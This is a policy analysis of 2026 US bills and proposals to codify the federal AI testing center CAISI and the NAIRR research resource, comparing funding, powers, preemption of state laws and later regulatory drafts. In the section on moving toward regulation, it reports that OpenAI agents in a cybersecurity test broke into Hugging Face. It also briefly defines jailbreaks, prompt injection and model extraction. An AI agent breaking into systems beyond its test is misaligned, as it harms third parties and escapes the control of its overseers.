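The bill lists 17 functions for the center. Several come from the 2024 version, such as supporting red-teaming, cataloging existing tests and developing ways to label AI-generated content. Others closely follow the Action Plan and would have the center help agencies evaluate the AI they use, meet with agencies and companies twice a year, and provide a toolkit for handling cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A few have little to do with testing models, such as listing the occupations that most need AI training and studying how the government could use AI to catch fraud. A center with $10 million a year could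 not do all 17 well. The bill does not rank them, so in practice the secretary would decide which to prioritize.

The bill also keeps the testbed program with the national laboratories, including its seven-year limit. NIST and the Energy Department would have a year to start the program. The White House science office (OSTP) could also set up prize competitions. Suggested subjects include interpretability, control, and "safety and controls" for AI applications.

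The sponsors dropped the nonprofit foundation to support NIST and Ted Cruz's section on race and sex in AI policy, both of which were in the version that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in 2024. Cruz may have needed that section less by 2026, since the Action Plan had already given him much of what he wanted. The sponsors kept the ban on China's participation in international AI coalitions and the checks on outside fellows who work for agencies.

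The sponsors also kept the confidentiality rule that the Future of Life Institute had criticized in 2024. NIST could give other agencies combined, anonymized data but apparently still could not share an individual company's confidential data with the Defense Department.

The Senate ordered a corrected reprint of the bill on March 19, according to BillTrack50's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

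### The House bill for CAISI

Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18. His cosponsors were Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans: Tracey Mann of Kansas, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House Science Committee. A week later the committee replaced the text with Obernolte's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version described below.

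The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST and three months to appoint a qualified director. The new name would keep the abbreviation CAISI.

The director would evaluate and improve AI systems' defenses against seven kinds of security threat. These include jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards; prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads; and extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or its contents.

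The director would set up a process for developers to volunteer their systems for classified or unclassified tests. The tests would cover risks to national or economic security, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could not sign testing agreements, but the director would still have to evaluate their systems and compare them with American ones.

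NIST's laboratories would develop voluntary standards with the center's support. The center would check whether companies adopt them and what stops those that don't. A June 16 draft, which the House Science Committee posted before the bill was introduced, would have had the center publish the standards itself after consulting AI developers. The substitute removed that duty, which fits the decision to take "Standards" out of the center's name.

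**Access to the White House.** The president's staff would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy they convene. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. For an office this small, that direct channel could matter more than some of its other duties, because it would make it harder for a secretary to suppress an unwelcome finding.

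Much of the testing would depend on what counts as a "covered artificial intelligence system". The bill leaves that definition to NIST and the center, which would have 180 days to publish it in coordination with OSTP, the intelligence agencies and others. The June 16 draft used the term "covered frontier system" and let NIST define it alone. The new term widens the possible scope beyond the most advanced models, but the coordination requirement gives more agencies a chance to narrow it.

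### Limits on the center's powers, staff and money

The director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, so companies could refuse to take part or ignore the results. If a company gave the center information, no level of government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The 2024 House bill had the same restriction.

The June 16 draft included a statement that the bill would not change any existing requirement to report information to the government, but the substitute omits it. A company might therefore argue that a regulator could not act on information the company was legally required to report, because the center also had it. Unlike the Senate bill, H.R. 9363 does not stop the center from sharing a company's information with other agencies for purposes other than regulation, so the center could warn the Defense Department about a dangerous model.

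The secretary could appoint as many employees as the center needed, plus up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal federal rules on hiring and pay. The experts could earn as much as the vice president. S. 3952 instead repeats the 2024 Senate provision, which allows 30 such experts across all of NIST.

The House cap allows no more than 15 people "under this subsection", which covers ordinary employees as well as experts. Read literally, it would limit all hiring through this provision to 15 people, about half the institute's staff in early 2025. Obernolte evidently meant to limit only the experts, and NIST could still use its general hiring powers, but a secretary who wanted a tiny center could cite the literal wording.

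The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. However, the whole section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the center's statutory basis would end in December 2031, nine months before the end of the last authorized fiscal year. NIST could then keep the center open under its general powers, as it does now, or close it.

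The expiry would also end the protections for companies' information. If a company shared details of a flaw in the fourth year, a regulator might be able to use them two years later. Existing public-records exemptions for trade secrets would still apply, but companies might become more cautious about sharing information as the expiry date approached.

The substitute has other signs of haste. Its table of contents still lists the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", and it calls the head of NIST the under secretary for "Standards and Innovation" instead of "Standards and Technology". Both mistakes are easy to fix before a floor vote.

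### From safety to security

The substitute for H.R. 9363 does not contain the word "safety." Obernolte's 2024 bill included the word in all four of the center's purposes, and that bill's official title, as Hendrix quotes it, referred to the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 title refers only to research, development and evaluation.

| Subject | House bill of 2024, as introduced | H.R. 9363, June 2026 substitute |
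|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Main concern | Robustness, resilience and safety | National and economic security |
| Deadline to set it up | None, and only if money is available | 60 days |
| Testing AI systems | Allowed | Required |
| Director | Head of NIST or a designee | Separate director, due within three months |
| Outside advice | A consortium | Consultation as the director sees fit |
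| Money authorized | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| End date | Six years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

The Senate bill changed less, because the Commerce Committee had already removed "safety" from the institute's mission and duties in 2024. The committee left the word in the institute's name, and the sponsors removed it from there in 2026. *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the announcement from the committee's Democratic side, still has a heading about authorizing the "NIST AI Safety Institute". It also quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praising the bill for creating a consortium around "AI safety best practices". The provision that creates the consortium does not mention safety.

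H.R. 9363 would require the center to measure AI risks "including" those to national and economic security, so the secretary could have it study other dangers but would not have to. The seven listed threats mostly concern people who attack or misuse a model. They do not include a model behaving dangerously without an attacker, although the center's work on reliability and interpretability might cover some such cases.

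The newer House bill, H.R. 9363, is stronger in one respect because it orders the center's director to test AI systems, while the 2024 bill would only have allowed the center to do so. For someone worried mainly that a future administration might stop government testing altogether, that requirement is probably better than a weaker duty that includes the word "safety."

### The June 25 markup

The House Science Committee considered ten AI bills on June 25 and approved both H.R. 9363 and H.R. 2385, the House CREATE AI Act, 29 to 0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, supported both. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), she called CAISI "a bipartisan initiative" and said the CREATE AI Act had been ready to pass in the previous Congress.

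The committee adopted three Democratic amendments to H.R. 9363 by voice vote. One, by Bill Foster of Illinois, added AI agents to the center's standards work. His *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) covers the testing of systems that can take "self-directed actions in service of a goal specified by the user," whether or not they meet the definition of "covered".

Foushee's amendment added language on explainability and interpretability, though the bill already mentioned interpretability as part of the work on security and reliability. The committee's markup record describes the addition as research, but the amendment text published by the House Science Committee does not create a research program. It directs the center to support standards for tests that help people understand how covered systems work.

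George Whitesides of California amended the bill to cover automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do AI research and development by themselves. His amendment, published by the House Science Committee, would let the center's voluntary agreements include tests for the risks of such systems where "practicable and appropriate". That wording would let a director skip the tests, but the amendment does add a danger that does not depend on an outside attacker. The center would also have to track how well AI can contribute to scientific breakthroughs.

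Foushee withdrew a broader amendment. In the markup record, the only listed change is the addition of child safety assessments, but the House Science Committee Democrats' *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would also have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of threats. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If the committee had adopted the amendment, a future director would have had a clear duty to work on misalignment, the problem many AI safety researchers worry about most.

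The committee also approved a separate bill, H.R. 9333, under which NIST would run a voluntary program for reporting flaws and failures in AI systems. The program resembles the work on tracking harmful incidents that senators cut from the institute's duties in 2024.

### The argument over money and hiring

Obernolte offered an amendment to his own bill to raise the authorized sum from $20 million to $100 million a year, and another to remove the limit of 15 technical experts. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, he called the lower sum "insufficient" for everything the center would have to do. He then withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount of money or number of experts. He expected to have a better idea of the amount when the bill was ready for the House floor.

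Babin gave a more political reason for waiting. In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, he said he fully supported more money for the center and that the right amount might be even higher than the amendments proposed. But he wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill," and he promised to work with the sponsors on the amount.

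Babin did not say who might object. The most likely objectors are House Republicans who dislike new spending, since party leaders resisted AI bills on those grounds in 2024. A bill that costs $20 million a year is also easier to pass under the House's fast procedure, which needs a two-thirds majority. This is a guess, since nobody at the markup mentioned a particular threat.

A similar postponement happened in September 2024, when Democrat Haley Stevens withdrew an amendment to remove the earlier House bill's $10 million limit. By 2026 the Republican sponsor and chair were both asking for more money, so the committee was no longer the obstacle.

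The higher figure is not excessive by international standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of S. 3952, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. Ten times CAISI's current $10 million budget is $100 million.

Waiting could limit the center's funding if Congress never returns to the question, because House members could object to anything above $20 million as unauthorized. S. 3952 names no sum, so it sets no such ceiling, but it also gives the appropriations committees no target. The cap of 15 experts on special pay could matter just as much. Even with $100 million, the center would struggle to compete with AI companies for staff under that cap.

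### What a commerce secretary could still do

Under either bill, the commerce secretary would need an act of Congress to close CAISI, change its legal name or move it out of NIST. H.R. 9363 would provide that protection for only five years. It would also let the secretary study whether to move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency, but the study would go to Congress, and the bill does not authorize either change. Had either bill been law, President Trump's 2026 order to call AI "super intelligence" could not have changed the center's legal name, although officials might still have used a different one in public.

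Neither bill sets a minimum number of employees, so neither would have prevented the mass firings the administration planned in February 2025. They also would not stop the White House from hiring away the center's leaders, as it planned to do in October 2026. H.R. 9363 requires the secretary to appoint a first director within three months but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. S. 3952 does not require the center to have a director, although it mentions one in a later section.

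S. 3952 would let a secretary who disliked testing do very little of it. The center would have to assess AI systems, but it could work from public information, and the bill does not require a set number of tests. H.R. 9363 would make testing harder to avoid by requiring a process for voluntary agreements and evaluations of both American and foreign systems. The secretary could still press for a narrow definition of "covered" systems, or the director could test only a few. An annual report to Congress on the center's budget, goals and priorities would make neglect easier to notice, but publishing evaluations is optional, so the director could keep them all secret.

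The Senate bill protects international work more than H.R. 9363 does. It would require the center to coordinate with similar bodies abroad and NIST to seek coalitions with friendly governments on AI standards. H.R. 9363 permits but does not require the director to share information and exchange staff with foreign institutes, so a future secretary could end the partnership with Britain without breaking that law.

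### Two versions of the CREATE AI Act

Young introduced the Senate *CREATE AI Act* (2026), S. 4441, on April 29, 2026, with Republican Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker. The same four senators had introduced the 2023 version. Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the House bill, *H.R. 2385* (2025), on March 26, 2025, and announced it the following week. By September 2026 it had 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025).

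The most important difference between the two bills is whether NSF would have to establish NAIRR. The Senate bill would require it within a year. The Lobby News' summary, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), notes that the original House bill also required it. But the committee replaced that text with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which would require NSF to establish NAIRR only if NSF's director determines that the pilot "is successful."

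The substitute does not define success or set a deadline for the decision. It identifies the pilot by Biden's executive order, which Trump has revoked. The substitute turned a requirement into something closer to a choice, though the committee's record describes it as making "conforming and technical changes". NSF's current leaders would probably approve the pilot, since they have already paid for a five-year operations center. If no earlier director had made the decision, one who opposed NAIRR could leave it without a statutory basis by never deciding.

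Both bills have a simpler governance structure than the 2023 version, which would have split control between NSF and a steering group under OSTP. The Senate bill would put a NAIRR office inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. The office would plan the budget and could hand day-to-day tasks to one or more outside organizations. An advisory committee would review the office's work. This largely addresses the American Action Forum's complaint about overlapping responsibilities, but other agencies would lose much of their influence, which the NAIRR task force had wanted to avoid.

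Under the House substitute, NSF's director would oversee NAIRR in coordination with an existing interagency committee, and the bill would not create an office for it. The director could choose an outside operator but would not have to, even though the bill assigns that operator most of the practical work, including modernizing the system, training users and publishing annual reports. The substitute drops the advisory committees that were in the original bill, the text of which is on Congress.wiki's *H.R. 2385* (2025). Staff would have to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, which could make hiring harder in a field with many foreign researchers.

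The committee adopted an amendment from Foushee to ensure that NAIRR's resources work together.

Both bills would open NAIRR to researchers, teachers and students at US universities and nonprofits, and at small companies that have received federal funding. Employees of federal agencies and federally funded research centers could use it if their work required it, and the Senate bill would extend the same access to employees of Congress and the courts.

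The Senate bill would exclude anyone who works for or acts on behalf of the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, while the House bill would exclude any institution that operates "within a foreign country of concern." Taken literally, the House wording could exclude everyone at an American university with a campus in China.

**Private contributions.** Both bills would let companies donate computing, data and models, but neither would require them to. The House substitute goes further, providing that NSF "shall seek to partner" with industry and others to obtain donations. Neither bill limits NAIRR's dependence on any one company or specifies what a donor may receive in return. NSF would have to publish only broad categories of resources and, under the House substitute, categories of sources, so the public might never learn how much a particular company gave.

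**Funding.** Neither bill authorizes a specific sum. The version the House committee approved in 2024 did, so the House has moved toward the Senate. Both bills would let NSF charge some users if it also offered free access. Agencies normally have to turn such fees over to the Treasury, but the Senate bill would let NAIRR's office keep and spend them "without further appropriation". The House bill would also let NSF keep the fees but is less explicit about spending them. Fees from university researchers are unlikely to cover the cost of running a national computing system.

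The House substitute authorizes other agencies to contribute resources or money, and directs the Energy Department and NIST to support NAIRR where "practicable and appropriate". These provisions could help an administration move computing time to NSF if it wants to, but that condition also makes it easy to refuse.

The bills also lack the 2023 requirement to reserve computing for research on AI safety and related subjects. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Sen. Todd Young, says S. 4441 will "focus on improving the safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of AI". In the same announcement, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the bill would better fund research on preventing a loss of control over AI. Researchers could use NAIRR for that, but S. 4441 doesn't mention safety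 or reserve any computing for it. The House substitute mentions safety only in provisions on training users and reviewing NAIRR's resources.

Of the two bills, the Senate's would make it harder for an NSF director to neglect NAIRR, because it would require an office, an annual public report and some free access. But free access would depend on "available funds", with no minimum amount of computing, so a director could comply with a small staff, a website and a few donated machines.

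### The four bills compared

| | S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | S. 4441, Senate CREATE AI Act | H.R. 2385, House CREATE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, at NIST | Center for AI Security and Innovation, at NIST | NAIRR, at NSF | NAIRR, at NSF, if its director finds the pilot successful |
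| Main duties | Develop voluntary best practices and tests, and support standards | Test AI for security risks, sign voluntary agreements and compare US and foreign systems | Connect researchers and educators with computing, data, software and training | Same as the Senate bill |
| Sum authorized | None for the center | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | None | None |
| Duration | No end date for the center; testbeds end after seven years | Five years | No end date | No end date |
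| Sponsors | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats | 4 Republicans, 1 Democrat at introduction | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats | 9 Republicans, 26 Democrats by September 2026 |
| Latest action by the end of June 2026 | Senate ordered a corrected reprint, March 19 | House Science approved it 29-0, June 25 | Referred to Senate Commerce, April 29 | House Science approved it 29-0, June 25 |

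## What has held up the 2026 bills

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, for CAISI, and H.R. 2385, for NAIRR, on June 25, 2026, with no votes against either, but neither had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the full House had not taken up any of the eleven, which presumably include these two. Neither appears to have had a floor vote since.

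Their Senate counterparts, S. 3952 and S. 4441, have made even less progress. Both need a markup in the Senate Commerce Committee, and there is no sign that its chair, Ted Cruz, has scheduled one. There is no good evidence that anyone has attached any of the four bills to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, the kind of must-pass bill that sponsors were counting on in 2024. On December 6, all four bills were still pending, four weeks before they expire.

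### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, three weeks before the markup, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed another way to write both bodies into law. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them in releasing a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing it.

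The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers CAISI in section 102 and NAIRR in section 423. It also covers rules for AI developers, whistleblower protection, job training, cybersecurity and much else. The most disputed part was a provision for federal law to displace some state AI laws for three years.

The strictest rules would have applied to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They would also have had to report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an outside auditor twice a year. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

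CAISI would have supervised the auditors. An organization that wanted to audit AI companies would have applied to CAISI for a license, showing that it was independent of the industry and explaining how it planned to test companies' safeguards. Once a developer hired a licensed auditor, it would have had to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems. The auditor would have reported to CAISI. The center's director could have ordered extra audits, revoked an auditor's license or referred a developer to the attorney general, but could not have fined a developer or blocked a model.

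H.R. 9363 allows none of this because it gives the center no regulatory or enforcement authority. The draft would also have provided more money and staff.

| | June 4 draft | H.R. 9363, as approved in committee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's authority over companies | Licenses their auditors and can order extra audits | None |
| Sum authorized | $100 million a year for three years | $20 million a year for six years |
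| Other income | Fees from auditors and large developers | None |
| Technical experts on special pay | No limit | Up to 15 |
| Place in government | Commerce Department | NIST, within the Commerce Department |
| End date | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

The fees could have mattered as much as the $100 million, because CAISI could have spent them without an appropriation from Congress.

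The schedule was tight. The commerce secretary would have had 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint a director. Large developers would have needed a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, leaving the new director about seven months to write the rules, review applications and issue licenses. The audit requirement would have expired two years after that, after four or five audits of each company.

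The draft also gave CAISI 27 duties, including several from S. 3952 that have little to do with testing models. It directed CAISI to refer problems found in audits for enforcement, but this conflicted with its ban, also in H.R. 9363, on using a company's information to regulate that company. A developer could have argued that its own audit results could not be used for enforcement.

The draft restored much of the 2023 CREATE AI Act's plan for NAIRR, including the share of computing reserved for safety research. NSF would have had a year to establish the resource, whether or not its director judged the pilot a success. Young companies with fewer than 500 employees could have used it too. The draft authorized no sum for NAIRR, but it let the resource accept cash as well as services and equipment from companies.

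The draft would have protected NAIRR better than the version of H.R. 2385 that the House Science Committee approved three weeks later, which leaves the decision to NSF's director. It would have given NAIRR a permanent legal basis but no money. CAISI would have received a lot of money for a short time.

### The dispute over state laws

Preemption had already failed once in this Congress. Cruz had championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

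The June draft was narrower. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how companies release and use AI, and general laws, such as those on fraud, would still have applied.

Trahan's office published a list of laws the draft would affect, Roll Call reported. California would have lost a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the draft itself treats that as preemption. In return, state attorneys general could have received companies' reports and sued to enforce the federal rules.

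Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a maximum, even though states had often acted on technology while Congress stalled. His group had been running ads in Trahan's state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he thought it offered too little in exchange for preempting state laws. He pointed out that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. The draft would have left most of those laws in place, since they mainly govern how companies offer their products. His point is therefore a stronger argument against treating the draft as a complete national standard than against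 its preemption clause.

Opposition also came from the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The critics could have emphasized the timing more. The draft would have displaced state laws as soon as it was enacted, but large developers would have had a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. For up to a year, a company that had been following California's safety law might have had no legal duty to have a safety plan. The sponsors could have fixed this by delaying the preemption until the federal duties began.

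### What the package offered the smaller bills

Congressional leaders rarely make time for a bill to fund a $10 million center, but they might for a national AI law that large companies want. A package would also have let the parties trade. Republicans who wanted one national rule could have accepted a better-funded CAISI in exchange, and Democrats who wanted audits could have accepted a temporary preemption of state laws.

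The June draft combined provisions on CAISI with preemption, which gave CAISI's supporters a reason to oppose the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation had organized the 2024 campaign to write the AI Safety Institute into law, and the Alliance for Secure AI had praised S. 3952 in February. Both groups publicly opposed the preemption within hours of the draft's release.

The package also brought in disputes unrelated to either body. One section would have renewed a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Roll Call reported that political objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency had helped hold up a long-term renewal of that law. Other sections dealt with layoffs and whistleblowers, so several more committees would probably have wanted a say.

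Obernolte limited the risk by introducing H.R. 9363 separately on June 18, two weeks after releasing the draft. The unanimous votes a week later suggest that the argument over state laws had not hurt support for the smaller bills in committee. Keeping both options open was sensible, but it also gave House leaders an excuse to wait and see whether the larger bill would win enough support.

In late July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower successor, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that its requirements varied with the developer's size.

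The new bill would have preempted fewer state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised that change in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the bill would still have displaced the main frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. The commentary also criticized the sponsors for dropping the whistleblower protections, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* made both complaints.

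### A new office instead of CAISI

The FRONTIER Act separated the fight over state laws from the CAISI and NAIRR bills, but it created a different problem for CAISI by giving the job of supervising auditors to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

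An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI. A single line in the bill's definitions would create the new office. The bill authorized no money for it, gave it no special power to hire experts and allowed it to charge only limited fees. Even so, the under secretary would have had to write the main rules within 180 days.

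The essay expressed doubt that this would work better than using CAISI, even though the center had recently lost its director, Chris Fall, and Paul Christiano. That seems right, at least for the first year. CAISI already had testers, agreements with five companies and experience with unreleased models, while the under secretary would first have had to find an office and staff.

If Congress had passed H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act together, the Commerce Department would have had two AI offices. CAISI would have run voluntary tests, and the under secretary would have supervised compulsory audits. This division makes some sense because companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But the two offices would have competed for the same few experts, and the one with legal powers would probably have become more important.

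### From voluntary tests to regulation

When the year began, the main question for Congress was whether to give a voluntary testing center a legal basis. By December, several members wanted the government to be able to stop companies from releasing dangerous models.

In June, the White House was still relying on companies' cooperation. Days before the Great American AI Act appeared, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Such an order can add to CAISI's work, but it cannot establish the center in law or require companies to submit models.

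In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, responded by seeking a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and new language on containing AI models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

On September 16, ten House members wrote to House leaders about the attack. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) quotes them saying that committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills" the House could take up. Three Republicans signed, including Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who both sponsor H.R. 9363. Don Beyer, who leads the NAIRR bill with Obernolte, organized the letter with Trahan.

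**The White House accord.** Trump and a group of AI companies signed voluntary commitments on September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. This resembles the audit plan in the June draft, but a White House task force set the deadline, and no law requires the companies to meet it. The accord puts the White House in charge of work that the draft would have given to CAISI, though CAISI may still help with the standards.

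On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Senate Commerce, published principles for regulating AI that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The principles cannot create, replace or strengthen an agency, but they suggest that she now wanted Congress to go further than S. 3952, a bill she had sponsored seven months earlier that leaves testing voluntary.

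By December 4, Congress had three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on private auditors, supervised by a new regulator, so it would probably still bypass CAISI. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

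Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It too would use private auditors and a new regulator. It is unclear whether that regulator would absorb CAISI or work alongside it.

The SAFE AI Act would strengthen CAISI the most. Beyer released it as a discussion draft with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. CAISI could order a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of its research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In June, the House Science Committee had added only voluntary tests on that subject.

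Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. CAISI would need much of that time to hire and prepare.

| Proposal or action in 2026 | Effect on CAISI | Legal power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Kept, with a statute for five years | None |
| Executive order, June | No change to its legal basis | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Kept for three years and given regulatory powers | CAISI and the attorney general |
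| FRONTIER Act, July | Bypassed | New under secretary and the commerce secretary |
| White House accord, September | Partly bypassed | None |
| Cantwell's framework, October | Not settled | Would need a bill |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Probably bypassed | New regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | New regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Given legal powers | CAISI and the commerce secretary |

These proposals make H.R. 9363 a harder choice for anyone who wants regulation. The bill would give CAISI a secure legal basis now, but it would also ban regulatory use of companies' information. Congress would have to repeal or amend that ban before CAISI could become an effective regulator, and companies would fight to keep it.

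### The reasons for the delay

The sponsors' only stated reason for holding back H.R. 9363 concerns money and staff. Obernolte and Brian Babin, the House Science chair, said in June that they would settle the center's funding before a floor vote, and Obernolte also left the limit on experts undecided. But this cannot explain why H.R. 2385 has stalled too, since that bill authorizes no specific sum.

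Lack of floor time is also a weak explanation in the House, where bills with this much support can use the fast procedure. The Associated Press reported that the House passed a bill on data centers' energy costs on September 16, the day of the letter to House leaders, so leaders could evidently find time for a bill related to AI when they wanted to.

Although the dispute over preemption is well documented, there is little documentation of how it has affected the smaller bills. Neither H.R. 9363 nor H.R. 2385 would displace any state law, and Carson, Steinhauser and Roy objected to the package. House leaders may have held back the two bills to make a larger AI package more attractive. They could offer Democrats a center that both parties support in exchange for preemption, but they would lose that bargaining power if the center passed by itself. This explanation best fits both bills, but no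 House leader has confirmed it.

In the Senate, Cruz may be holding up the bills, since he helped block the institute bill in 2024 and now decides which bills get a markup. His main complaints in 2024 were about Biden's order and the institute's work on subjects like bias, but the Trump administration has since revoked the order and changed the center's mission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has also endorsed codifying CAISI. Cruz may still object, he may want to use the bills to bargain for preemption, which he has long supported, or he may just have other priorities. No public statement from 2026 establishes the reason.

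The White House may also see less need for a statute than it did in January. The accord gives it commitments from the largest companies without a vote in Congress or a law limiting what it can do with CAISI. But Kratsios has not withdrawn his support, so this too is a guess.

The Hugging Face attack could have helped or hurt the bills. It gave members a strong reason to pass something quickly, and the September letter was a request for leaders to do so. But it also made a voluntary center look like a modest response. The members who wanted tougher rules do not seem to have blocked the smaller bills, since Trahan and Beyer led the call to move the bills committees had already approved.

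### What happens on January 3

Any of the four bills that is not law by January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with different leaders.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues. Cruz and Babin will therefore lose their chairs. If Democrats follow the usual practice of promoting their top member on each committee, Cantwell would return as chair of Senate Commerce and Zoe Lofgren would take over House Science, although the parties still have to confirm their choices.

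That would remove the most likely obstacle in the Senate committee. Cantwell has led or cosponsored both Senate bills for the center, and Lofgren supported H.R. 9363 and H.R. 2385 in June. But both would have to work with a Republican president, and most bills would still need 60 votes to overcome an objection in the Senate. Cantwell would also have to decide whether to move a voluntary CAISI bill quickly or hold it for the regulation she proposed in October, much the same choice Obernolte faced in June.

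## What Congress has paid, fiscal years 2024 to 2027

While the bills to codify CAISI and NAIRR were pending, Congress funded both through annual appropriations. CAISI has received about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, and the NAIRR pilot received $30 million for fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for fiscal 2027, but by December 6 Congress had passed only a stopgap spending bill.

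| Fiscal year | Body | President's request | House figure | Senate figure | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Safety Institute | None, as it did not exist yet | — | — | $10 million |
| 2024 | NAIRR pilot | — | — | — | — |
| 2025 | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | — | — | — | No separate sum; full-year continuing resolution |
| 2025 | NAIRR pilot | — | — | — | No separate sum; full-year continuing resolution |
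| 2026 | CAISI | — | — | — | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 | NAIRR pilot | — | $25 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 2027 | CAISI | $27 million | No sum in the bill's text | — | Undecided; stopgap to December 11 |
| 2027 | NAIRR pilot | — | — | — | Undecided; stopgap to December 11 |

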